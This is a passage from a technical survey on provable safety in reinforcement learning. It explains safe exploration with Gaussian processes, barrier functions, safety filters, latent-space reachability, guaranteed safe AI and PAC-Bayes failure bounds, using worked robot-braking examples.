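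In Berkenkamp and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the agent started with a model that had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, its estimated safe region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. However, they departed from the theorem by setting β to 2, because the theoretical value made learning slow. They note that the resulting band is reliable for each state separately, not for all states at once.

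### From safe states to safe policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply the expansion rule to whole policies. Their agent starts with some policies that keep the expected cost of an episode within a budget d. A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ for which

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

P(π′) is the highest expected cost of the known policy π′ under any model that fits the data, and D limits how much that cost can change when the agent switches from π′ to π. If the budget is 10 and π′ has an expected cost of at most 7, every policy within a distance of 3 is safe.

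As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, although the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. Their proof assumes that the transitions and costs are Lipschitz continuous, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the transition function has a bounded norm in the function space of a known kernel. The agent must also start with at least one safe policy.

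The theorem also gives a number of episodes after which the agent's policy is nearly the best it can safely reach. That number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the agent explored for ten episodes without behaving unsafely. A version that planned with only the model's average prediction did behave unsafely, although it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks. They let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because a network with random initial weights cannot predict what is safe. After this warm-up, the agent still violated the constraints sometimes, but much less than earlier methods did.

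Finding the worst model that fits the data is usually impossible in practice, so implementations approximate it and lose the guarantee. Vignola and colleagues avoid the search by checking each policy against their finite set of sampled models, which they draw at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ of the true transitions. Tightening the cost limit by

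ζ √n T² C / ω

covers the remaining difference, where n is the number of state variables, T the length of an episode, C the highest cost per step and ω the size of the random disturbances. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode. Their premises are similar to those of As and colleagues, except that the initial safe policy must leave some margin under every model the agent considers possible at the start.

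For four state variables, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, the proof requires at least 200 million samples, before counting the extra samples needed to make ζ small. With T = 100, C = 1, ω = 0.1 and an initial margin of 1, ζ must be below 0.000005. Vignola and colleagues describe the sample requirement as a conservative worst case. They used 30 samples in their pendulum and cart-pole simulations, and the agent stayed within the safety limit throughout. Their main simulations used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover, but a comparison run with the sampling method from the proof also recorded no violations.

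They also tested the approach on a real remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to drive around a barrier of tyres. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs, using five neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It improved on the original policy and kept the average energy lost in collisions within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the networks' average prediction lost more energy in collisions. These results are encouraging, but Vignola and colleagues say the guarantee does not extend to the neural-network version.

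### Learning without resets

Both of these methods require the machine to return to a starting position after each episode. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. The agent begins in a known safe set, where a backup policy can keep it indefinitely. Every plan it makes must obey the safety limits and end in the safe set under all the models that fit the data. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the agent would learn something.

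The agent may never reach the informative state, because it does not know exactly how it will move. Prajapat and colleagues show that it learns something anyway. If it follows the planned path closely, it gets near enough to the informative state to take a useful measurement. If it strays too far, its model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and it now has data from there.

"Too far" depends on how quickly errors grow. If the model's error and the random disturbance together are at most e per step, the planned and actual paths differ after h steps by at most

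e (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

With e = 0.01 and h = 20, the limit is 0.09 for L = 0.9 but 1.87 for L = 1.2. When L is greater than 1, the proof's requirements grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so assuming smoothness is much less useful for machines that amplify small errors.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system obeys its limits at every time step, which is a stronger guarantee than a bound on average cost. They also prove that learning ends in finite time with a nearly optimal policy for a plan of fixed length. They assume that disturbances are bounded and that transitions are smooth, fitting a known kernel with a known norm bound. The agent must be able to steer between any two states in the initial safe set, and the performance result also requires it to already know the transitions there accurately.

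They tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated car with four. Its total shortfall in performance relative to an agent that knew the true transitions was about ten times smaller than that of two simpler methods, one that did not learn and one that explored before pursuing the task. Computing a sequence of commands for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

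A method of this kind cannot find every safe policy. If only unsafe policies lie between two groups of safe ones, an agent that starts in one group cannot reach the other by small safe steps. Prajapat and colleagues, and Vignola and colleagues, therefore compare their agents only with policies connected to the starting ones.

### Faster estimates

The computing time for a standard Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann replace the Gaussian process with a local average. Their agent estimates the safety of a map cell by averaging the measurements taken within a distance λ of it. Each new measurement affects only nearby cells, so the time per update does not grow with the amount of data.

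The true value at each measured spot is within Lλ of the value at the cell, so the average of those values is too. Measurement noise adds a second term to the error bound, which shrinks as the agent collects more data. The expansion rule works as before, with the same conditions about reaching new states and returning from them. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They assume a known L, noise without very large outliers, a safe starting set and complete knowledge of where each action leads.

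They tested the method in a simulation that used terrain data from Mars. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the map. The agent finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time and entered no unsafe cells, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and entered one. They also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, against 674 for the other method. The map has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, so the larger figure cannot be a count of different cells.

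With L = 0.08 per cell and λ = 1 cell, the local average can be off by up to 0.08 however much data the agent collects. On level ground, even with unlimited measurements, the agent could certify cells only up to 5.9 cells away, compared with 6.9 if it knew the exact value. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more steps to explore.

### Assuming the form of the equations

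A designer can also assume that the transitions follow equations of a known form, with only some of the numbers unknown. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a linear system whose states and actions must stay within fixed limits. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the action, so the agent has to learn only the weights.

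Suppose a system has one variable, which moves from x to ax in each step, where a is unknown. If tests at x = 1 determine the next state to within 0.01, they also determine a to within 0.01. The prediction at x = 50 is wrong by at most 50 × 0.01, or 0.5. In general, if the error in the matrix of weights is at most ε, the error in the prediction is at most ε‖x‖, a bound that grows in proportion to the distance from the origin.

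The linear assumption makes distant predictions much more useful than a Lipschitz bound does. If the designer knows only that the model's error changes by at most 0.2 per unit of distance, an error of 0.01 at x = 1 could grow to 9.81 at x = 50, and further tests near x = 1 would hardly reduce that worst case. In the linear system, a hundred times as many tests typically reduce the error at x = 50 from 0.5 to 0.05.

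But the system may look linear only near the origin. Suppose the true next state is ax + 0.0001x³. At x = 1 the extra term is 0.0001, far too small for tests with an error of 0.01 to detect. At x = 50 it is 12.5, or 25 times the supposed maximum error. The guarantee is therefore false, even though the agent's data fit the linear model and its calculation is correct for a linear system.

Even when the system really is linear, simply updating the policy partway through a run can break the safety limits or leave the agent with no permitted plan. *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (2021) describes the earlier method as offline, because the policy does not improve until learning has finished. The paper presents an algorithm that updates the policy during a single run and still guarantees that it meets the constraints.

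Other methods make less restrictive assumptions. Wachi and colleagues prove that one version of their algorithm is safe by assuming a generalised linear model, in which a fixed function turns a weighted sum of known features into the safety cost. An agent that learns in one corridor how much each feature matters can use the same weights in the next.

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses a model of the form

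x′ = f(x) + G(x) u

The next state x′ may depend on the present state x in a complicated way, but it changes linearly with the action u. If u is a single number, testing two actions in a state is enough to predict the result of every other action there, apart from noise. The agent needs another assumption to generalise to other states, because linearity in u gives no information about them. The method also uses adaptive conformal prediction to adjust its safety margin according to the model's recent errors.

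### The cost of extra dimensions

Assuming smoothness works best when the state has only a few variables. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.1 has about ten points along each axis. That makes about 100 points for a pendulum, which has an angle and a speed, and about a million for a drone with six state variables.

The larger grid is also less precise. Berkenkamp and colleagues measure distance by adding the differences along all the axes, so a state in the middle of a grid cell is 0.1 from the nearest grid point in two dimensions but 0.3 away in six. The safety margin therefore has to be three times as large. Bringing the distance back to 0.1 requires reducing the grid spacing from 0.1 to 1/30, which takes 30⁶ points, or 729 million.

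Certification also needs more data as the number of dimensions grows. If each measured state certifies the states within a distance of 0.3, it covers at most about 28% of a unit square, so at least four measured states are needed to certify the whole square. In six dimensions, each covers less than 0.4% of the unit cube, so at least 266 are needed, even if the balls they certify could fit together without overlapping.

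Berkenkamp and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest using a fine grid only where needed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) notes that the computation required for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which a system can stay safe, also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The paper uses a Gaussian process and a backup policy prepared in advance, which takes over from the learning agent only when necessary. Prajapat and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues avoid a full grid by checking only the paths a plan could follow. This saves a great deal of computation, but the agent still needs an accurate model along those paths.

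### Cliffs and contacts

Assuming smoothness lets a machine learn about states outside its data by taking a short step, measuring, and using the result to decide how far to go next. For a slow robot on gently sloping ground, the assumption is plausible and the steps certified as safe are long enough to be useful.

The smoothness assumption fails where a small movement has a large effect. Suppose the floor has an open shaft 10 cm wide, halfway between the two spots where the robot measured 0.6. The Gaussian process gives a guaranteed value of 0.31 at the middle of the shaft, so the robot drives in. The expansion rule with L = 2 would not have certified that area, but it would wrongly certify a shaft 20 cm from a measured spot, inside the 0.3 m circle. The floor is level up to the shaft's edge, so the robot cannot detect the shaft from its measurements.

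Raising L does not help much. No finite L is large enough at a discontinuity, and Berkenkamp and colleagues note that in such a system even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. If the designer treats the edge as a very steep slope on which g falls from 0.6 to 0 within a millimetre, L has to be 600 per metre. Each measurement then certifies only a millimetre, even on the level parts of the floor, because the same L applies everywhere. Using a different L in each area would allow longer steps on the level parts, but the designer would have to know in advance where they are.

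Contact between objects causes the same difficulty. When a robot hand closes on a glass, the force is zero until the fingers touch it and then rises very quickly. If the force grows by 100 newtons per millimetre and the glass breaks at 20 newtons, the hand must stop within 0.2 mm of first touching it. Measurements taken before contact give no sign of where it will happen.

A better choice of g can sometimes avoid the problem. The distance from the robot to the nearest drop changes by at most one metre for each metre the robot moves, however sharp the edge is, so L = 1 is always correct. A robot that measures a distance of 0.6 m can safely move anywhere less than 0.6 m away. But this requires a sensor that detects every drop before the robot reaches it, and a scanner mounted too low to detect a shaft would show a clear floor.

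The expansion rule also works only if the distance between states reflects how similar they are in safety. Twelve metres along a corridor is close to 12.1 metres along the same corridor, but not to twelve metres along a corridor in another building, even though the numbers are identical. To use its data in the second building, the robot would need a description of states in which those close together are similarly safe, even when they are in different buildings.

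## Verifying a whole region or checking every action

A robot that relies on its own measurements detects an open shaft in the floor only when it is too late to stop. But an engineer can calculate a safe speed for every point on the floor before the robot has visited any of them, if the building's floor plan marks the shaft and the manufacturer has stated how hard the robot can brake. On this view, the robot has nothing to learn about an unseen state that a proof already covers.

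An engineer can use such a proof in two ways. One is to verify the robot's policy in advance for every state in a region, then let it run without further checks. This works best for a fixed policy that is simple enough to analyse. The other is to add a safety filter that checks each action the policy outputs. Because the filter tests only the action, not how the policy produced it, it works even with a large neural network that is still learning. But each check must finish before the robot has to move. Both methods require the model to be accurate in states the robot has not visited.

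### A barrier function for a braking robot

Engineers often verify a region with a barrier function, also called a barrier certificate, which gives each state a number h. The function is chosen so that no state with h of zero or more is harmful, and so that from any such state the machine can always keep h from falling below zero.

Suppose a robot is rolling towards a staircase at v metres per second, with d metres to go. It cannot reverse, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second. An emergency stop from speed v then takes v²/4 metres, which suggests the function

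h(d, v) = d − v²/4

This is the distance the robot would have left after an emergency stop. It has to meet three conditions.

1. Every harmful state has h below zero. Harm here means that the robot has passed the top stair, so d is negative. Since v²/4 is never negative, h is negative too.
2. Every starting state has h above zero. A robot that starts at rest ten metres from the stairs has h = 10.
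3. In every state with h of zero or more, some available action stops h from falling too fast. The designer sets the limit by choosing a function α that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. The rate of change of h must be at least −α(h).

The third condition plays the part of the second line in the induction proof, where every state in the safe set had a permitted action. For a machine whose motion depends linearly on its action a, it reads

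∇h(s) · (m(s) + b(s) a) ≥ −α(h(s))

Here ∇h(s) gives the change in h for a small change of state, m(s) is the machine's motion without any action, and b(s) a is the effect of the action. If α(h) = h and u is the robot's acceleration, the condition becomes −v − uv/2 ≥ −h. For a moving robot this is the same as

u ≤ 2(h/v − 1)

When the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is five metres from the top stair, h is 4 and the robot may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². At the same speed but two metres away, h is 1 and the robot must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At one metre, h is 0 and the robot must brake as hard as it can, which stops it exactly at the top stair. The formula never requires more than 2 m/s² of braking while h is zero or more, so the third condition holds throughout the region. If a robot starts with h = 4 and obeys the rule, h is at least 4e^−t after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

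An engineer can verify a policy by showing that the u it chooses always satisfies this inequality. The robot needs no data from the last metre before the stairs, because the algebra covers every distance and speed in the region.

However, the braking limit also assumes that the robot can brake at 2 m/s² over the last metre before the stairs. Suppose the floor there is wet and the brakes manage only 1 m/s². A robot travelling at 2 m/s, 1.1 metres from the stairs, has h = 0.1 and so counts as safe, but it needs about two metres to stop and goes over the edge at about 1.3 m/s.

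The usual remedy is to allow for a bounded error in the model. If the brakes could slow the robot at anywhere between 1 and 2 m/s², the engineer can use h = d − v²/2, so that the robot starts full braking two metres from the stairs instead of one. The proof then covers dry and wet floors, but not an icy floor where the robot slows at only 0.5 m/s².

A suitable function is rarely this easy to find. Krasowski and colleagues note that finding one is especially hard when obstacles move, and that the work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

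### Verifying a neural network

This algebra is hard to do by hand when the policy is a neural network, but a computer can take a range for each input and calculate a range that must contain the output. For example, if d is between 3 and 4 metres and v is between 1 and 2 m/s, a single calculation shows that h is at least 3 − 2²/4 = 2 for all of the infinitely many states in those ranges.

The calculated range is often wider than the true range. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always zero, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network. A policy that passes the test is safe under the model, but one that fails may also be safe.

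Anisimov and colleagues apply this method to a range of policies instead of a range of states. They want an agent to learn a new task without forgetting how to be safe at an old one. They start with a network that is safe in one layout of Frozen Lake and a list of every dangerous move there, then calculate how far each weight can change before the proof of safety fails. The agent then trains on a layout with holes in different places. After each update, any weight outside its permitted range is moved back to the nearest limit.

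Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. The safety test is whether the network gives the safe actions a combined probability of more than 75%. If it does, the unsafe action has less than 25% and at least one safe action has more than 25%. The agent always takes the most probable action, so it will choose a safe one. The range calculation finds the lowest combined probability that any permitted setting of the weights could produce.

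In ten runs on a small grid, agents retrained with limits on their weights always took a safe route through the old layout. Agents trained without those limits did so in 10% of cases. A standard method that only penalises changes to important weights raised this to 60%. All three groups learned the new layout perfectly, although on a larger grid the limits slightly reduced performance.

The guarantee depends on a complete and correct list of dangerous moves, which can be made because the grid has a finite number of known states. The guarantee also covers only the old layout, so the agent can fall into the new holes while it learns. The method prevents forgetting but does not protect the agent in an environment it has not seen.

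### A safety filter, step by step

The corridor of tiles can illustrate how a filter works. As before, the robot changes its speed by at most one at each step and then rolls forward. Its backup plan is to brake until it stops.

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses the model to predict the next state. If the model allows for errors, the filter predicts every state that the action could lead to.
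3. From each predicted state, the filter simulates the backup plan until the robot is in a known safe set. In this case, that means standing still before the stairs.
4. If none of the simulated states is harmful and the robot reaches the safe set in time, the robot carries out the proposed action. The filter stores the backup plan.
5. Otherwise, the robot follows the backup plan that the filter stored at the previous step.

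Suppose the robot is seven tiles from the stairs at speed two, and the policy proposes speeding up. This would put the robot four tiles away at speed three. From there, braking would bring it to two tiles away and then one, where it could stop, so the filter accepts the action.

The policy next proposes holding speed three, which would leave the robot one tile from the edge. Even full braking from there would carry it over, so the filter rejects the action. The robot brakes instead and ends up two tiles from the edge at speed two, as planned.

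The robot never has to find a safe action in an emergency, because the filter verified the current backup plan one step earlier. If the robot starts with a safe plan, then by induction it stays safe as long as the model is correct.

Now suppose the robot slides one tile too far when it first speeds up. It is then three tiles from the stairs at speed three, and no action can save it. The backup plan doesn't help, because the filter tested that plan with the same model that failed to predict the slide. If the model had allowed for a one-tile slide, the filter would have rejected the action at seven tiles.

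### What happens to a rejected action

The filter above replaces a rejected action with a backup. Krasowski and colleagues identified 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees and sorted them by how they correct the agent. In action replacement, the agent takes a backup action or a randomly chosen verified one. In action projection, it takes the verified action closest to the one the policy proposed. In action masking, the policy can choose only from verified actions.

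The experiments compared the three approaches on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone flying in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The filtered agents never broke the safety limits, while the unfiltered agents did so even after their performance had settled. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward of the three approaches and intervened least often.

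Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened also helped. With this penalty, agents using replacement or projection earned more on average than the unfiltered agents. But projection often left the machine at the edge of the safe set, where few verified actions remained and small rounding errors could make its calculation fail.

These experiments are good evidence that filters can work as designed without a large loss of reward. However, they did not test the filters in unfamiliar conditions, because the random disturbances came from the same bounded set that the researchers had used to calculate the safe set.

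The machine's estimate of its own state must also have a known error bound. Krasowski and colleagues point out that an autonomous machine therefore needs a verified perception system. A filter that calculates a safe speed from the distance to the stairs can't keep the machine safe if the perception system misidentifies the stairs as patterned carpet.

An agent can rely less on a single model by using several. The survey describes work by Fulton and Platzer (2019) in which the agent has a set of candidate models and is provably safe if at least one of them is correct at all times. A robot with models of dry and wet floors could brake early enough for both until its measurements ruled one out. The proof would not cover an icy floor if none of the models included ice.

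A filter that is too cautious can stop an agent from doing its job. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a "perfect" filter, the best policy an agent can learn gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never causes harm. A perfect filter overrides an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, and building one would require knowing exactly where the safe set ends, including in places the agent has never been.

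Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by a backup policy, and checked that the car could come to a stop. It allowed no violations in five runs of each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, and allowed some violations, though fewer than agents without a filter. Testing in simulation favours the first method because the filter can predict the car's motion with the same program that moves the car, which it couldn't do on a real car.

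### Filtering with a learned model

When engineers have no accurate model, a filter can learn one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, by Goodall and Belardinelli, trains a Gaussian process on the machine's transitions. For each proposed action, the filter predicts a region of likely next states, then predicts the regions that would follow under a backup controller. It accepts the action only if all the regions stay within the safety limits and the last one lies inside a known safe set.

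Far from the data, the predicted regions become large and are likely to fail the check, so the backup controller takes over. The filter therefore tends to be more cautious in unseen states, which is an advantage over using a model that gives one confident prediction everywhere, provided that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are correct.

If the method permits a one in 10,000 chance of error per step, a run of 1,000 steps has at least a 90% chance of staying safe. This guarantee requires that the true transitions are smooth, the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, and the regions have roughly the shape that the method assumes.

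The guarantee is relative to a learned model, but it also depends on a backup controller and a set of safe states, which the agent cannot learn safely by itself. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designer supplies both, and that the controller can keep the machine within those states despite any expected disturbance. Someone must therefore understand the real machine well enough to identify the safe states before learning starts. The learned model then lets the machine leave those states and return.

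Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. The filter allowed some violations early in training, before the model was well calibrated, and none in the final tests. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven state variables, the filter overrode the policy at every step. The robot earned exactly the reward for staying upright, which suggests that it hardly hopped. They say that performance depends heavily on the backup controller and the size of the safe set, and that finding large enough safe sets for complex machines remains an open problem.

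### Filtering camera images

Some kinds of harm are hard to describe with a few state variables. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. An exact model would need the position of every sweet and the way the bag bends. Instead, they trained a neural network to summarise camera images as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and to predict how each action would change it.

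A second network learned to recognise spills in the latent states. It gives each state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if there has been a spill. The filter then needs to know whether a spill is still avoidable, and it estimates this with the value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. The value is the lowest score the robot would receive if it did everything it could to avoid a spill. If the bag looks fine now, with a score of 0.8, but the best available action leads to a value of −0.2, then V is −0.2 and a spill is already unavoidable. In a related simulation, a robot knocked some blocks so that they began to fall. The method recognised at step 14 that they would fall, while the network that detects harm recognised it only at step 28, when they were down.

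To train the model for the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter also let a well-trained policy work normally.

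They next replayed a recorded movement known to cause a spill, using bags the model had not seen. The filter still prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image network recognised the similarity between the bags but the model could not predict how the new ones would move. There were only a few trials, but they show that a filter can cope with a change of appearance and fail when the physics changes.

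Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a model only on recordings of a car going straight or turning left. The filter then treated states as unsafe if the car could avoid an obstacle only by turning right. With the M&M's, a gap in the data led to spills instead. Unless something else detects that a bag is unfamiliar, nothing makes the filter more cautious with it.

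This method has no formal guarantee. The model of motion, the spill detector and the estimate of V can all be wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues leave for future work the question of how these errors combine. Even if V were calculated exactly, any assurance would be relative to what the networks had learned from their data. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the model can predict, so the training data must include some examples of harm.

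### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from individual robots to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes methods that share three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, around these ideas.

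The braking robot has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the equations for distance and speed, its specification is that d must not become negative, and its verifier is the check of the three conditions on h. A general AI system would need a far larger model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build one. A simulator trained on data, whose inner workings nobody can inspect, ranks low. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still.

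The most general proof would hold in every possible world and so would need no particular model. It would remove the problem of generalisation but could establish very little. For example, it could not show that a moving robot is safe, because in some possible worlds the floor ends just ahead of the robot.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model of the world needs only enough detail to determine whether the system meets the specification, and can include uncertainty about the rest. This is their reply to the objection that the real world is too complex to model. For example, a model of the delivery robot can leave out the colour of the walls and give the strength of the brakes as a range.

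Basing a safety proof on the laws of motion works well for many engineering problems. These laws apply in corridors that no robot has entered, so the proof can cover a new corridor without any data from it. They also have far more evidence behind them than one robot could collect, which makes them a much better reason to trust a prediction than a neural network's success on similar images.

The model must also be right about particular facts in places where nobody has looked. Physics can be used to calculate the stopping distance for a given amount of friction, but not to determine whether the floor at tile forty-five is wet. The two buildings in the earlier example differed only in whether an unexplored part of the corridor had a floor. If the world model allows for both possibilities, no one can prove that entering that part is safe. If the model includes only the ordinary floor, the proof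 succeeds, but its conclusion is false in the building where the floor is missing.

The problem is worse for an AI system that gives advice or negotiates with people. No equation for how someone will react to a message is as reliable as the equation for braking. A model could allow for every possible reaction, but under that model almost any message might lead to harm, so the verifier could approve very little.

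Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup if observations contradict the model. This works when the error shows up early enough. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s tests its brakes five metres from the stairs and finds that they manage only 1 m/s² instead of 2. It needs two metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. But if only the last 1.1 metres of floor are wet, the robot detects the problem too late to stop. Monitoring is therefore most useful where small errors appear before large ones.

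### When proofs become cheap

The plan depends on proofs that would take human experts a very long time to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would help. That hope now looks realistic, because in 2026 AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software confirmed some of the results line by line.

Krasowski and colleagues list the need for expert knowledge of verification among the reasons why provably safe methods have had few real-world uses. An AI system could remove this obstacle by searching for barrier functions, trying many that fail. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because a separate program could check whether the function it finally proposed meets the required conditions.

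Making proofs easier could also let engineers use more realistic models. They often simplify a model to make a proof possible, for example by treating the floor as uniform or assuming a narrow range of braking strengths. A more capable prover might handle a model with varying friction and a wider range of braking strengths. Such a model is more likely to include the real floor, so the proof is more likely to apply there.

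A prover cannot check whether the model is accurate. Given a braking strength of 2 m/s², it can produce a valid proof that the robot at 1.1 metres is safe, but the robot will still fall if the floor is too wet for it to brake that hard. Proof-checking software does not detect the mistake either, because every step follows correctly from the stated braking strength.

When the model defines the environment, a proof about the model also holds in the environment. The rules of Frozen Lake specify where the holes are and what each move does, so a proof from those rules covers every square, including those the agent has never visited. If a grid is too large to check square by square, a better prover could make a guarantee possible. In a real corridor, someone must still test the brakes on a wet floor or have another good reason to believe the model's braking figure.

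## Certifying safety across a sample of environments

Some researchers look for an upper limit on the share of new environments in which a policy fails, rather than trying to prove anything about a particular unseen state. They test the policy on a random sample of environments, much as a factory tests a random sample of products to estimate the share that are faulty. If a robot has fallen on very few of a large random sample of office floors, it will probably fall on few of the others, even if an engineer cannot tell whether a particular tile is wet.

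### Three hundred floors without a fall

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses "environment" to mean everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the layout of obstacles, gusts of wind or an object to grasp. It assumes that the training environments and all later ones are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The method requires a way to sample from this distribution, but not a description of it.

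For the delivery robot, a draw could mean picking a floor at random from a list of every office floor where customers plan to use it. A policy's failure rate is then the chance that the robot comes to harm on a floor picked this way.

Suppose the finished policy runs once on each of 300 such floors and never falls. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't require a smoothness constant or a figure for the brakes. The robot passed through many unseen states during these runs, and any falls there would have been counted.

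The 1% limit is an average over floors, so a policy that falls every time on one floor in a hundred and never on the others still meets it. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect the people who work on that floor.

The calculation also requires floors that were not used to choose the policy. Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 candidate policies on the same 300 floors, and each has a true failure rate of 2%. Each candidate has a 0.23% chance (0.98³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 floors without a fall. If the candidates fail independently, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them does so. The engineer picks that one and reports a failure rate of at most 1%, half the true rate. Training a neural network searches far more than 1,000 candidates. In the extreme case, the network memorises a route for each of the 300 floors and falls down the stairs on a new one.

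The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy on 300 new floors. But if it falls and the engineer improves it, those floors have influenced the choice too, so the next test needs another 300. The engineer could instead keep the original floors and demand more confidence for each candidate. To be 95% sure about all 1,000 candidates at once, they can allow each only a 0.005% chance of a misleading record, which raises the limit from 1% to about 3.2%. This works for a list of 1,000 policies but not for a neural network, whose weights can take infinitely many values.

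### The PAC-Bayes bound

PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the late 1990s, also work for infinitely many policies. Before training, the engineer spreads probability over the possible policies. After training, the engineer spreads it again, in favour of policies that did well. The further the probability has moved, the larger the margin the bound adds to the failure rate seen in training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

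C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N )

- P₀, the prior, is the spread of probability before training. The bound holds for any prior, provided that the engineer fixes it without looking at the training environments.
- P, the posterior, is the spread after training. The robot draws a policy from P at random for each run.
- Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments. If a run costs 1 when the robot falls and 0 otherwise, this is the share of runs with a fall.
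- C(P) is the average cost over the whole distribution, which is the failure rate in new environments.
- KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. It is the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P, and it is zero if training changed nothing.

If the same 1,000 candidates have equal prior probability and the whole posterior is on one that had a clean record, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. With N = 300 and δ = 0.05, the other logarithm in the bound is 6.5, so the bound is √(13.4/600), or 15%.

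That is a weak result for a policy that never fell. A sharper version of the theorem usually needs a computer to solve, but for a clean record it reduces to

C(P) ≤ 1 − e^(−c), where c = [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / N

Here c is 0.045 and the limit is 4.4%. If 100 of the candidates had clean records and the engineer spread the posterior equally over them, the divergence would fall to ln 10, or 2.3, and the limit to 2.9%. A clean record that many candidates share is less likely to be luck. A network that has memorised 300 routes depends on very particular weights, which had almost no probability under the prior. If its divergence is 1,000, the limit is above 96% despite the perfect training record.

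### Policies for robots

PAC-Bayes bounds were already familiar in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples such as captioned pictures. Majumdar and colleagues applied them to robots by treating a whole run in one environment as a single example. They describe this as the first attempt at such guarantees for robots with continuous states, complicated motion and rich sensors.

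In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, steering by 20 distance readings. The method assigned probabilities to 50 steering rules. Majumdar and colleagues then compared its 99%-confidence limit on the collision rate with an estimate of the true rate from 100,000 further environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on failures | Estimated true failure rate |
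|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The limit held every time and moved closer to the true collision rate as the sample grew. Adding environments gave the researchers more information about the robot but hardly changed how often it collided, which remained about one environment in twelve.

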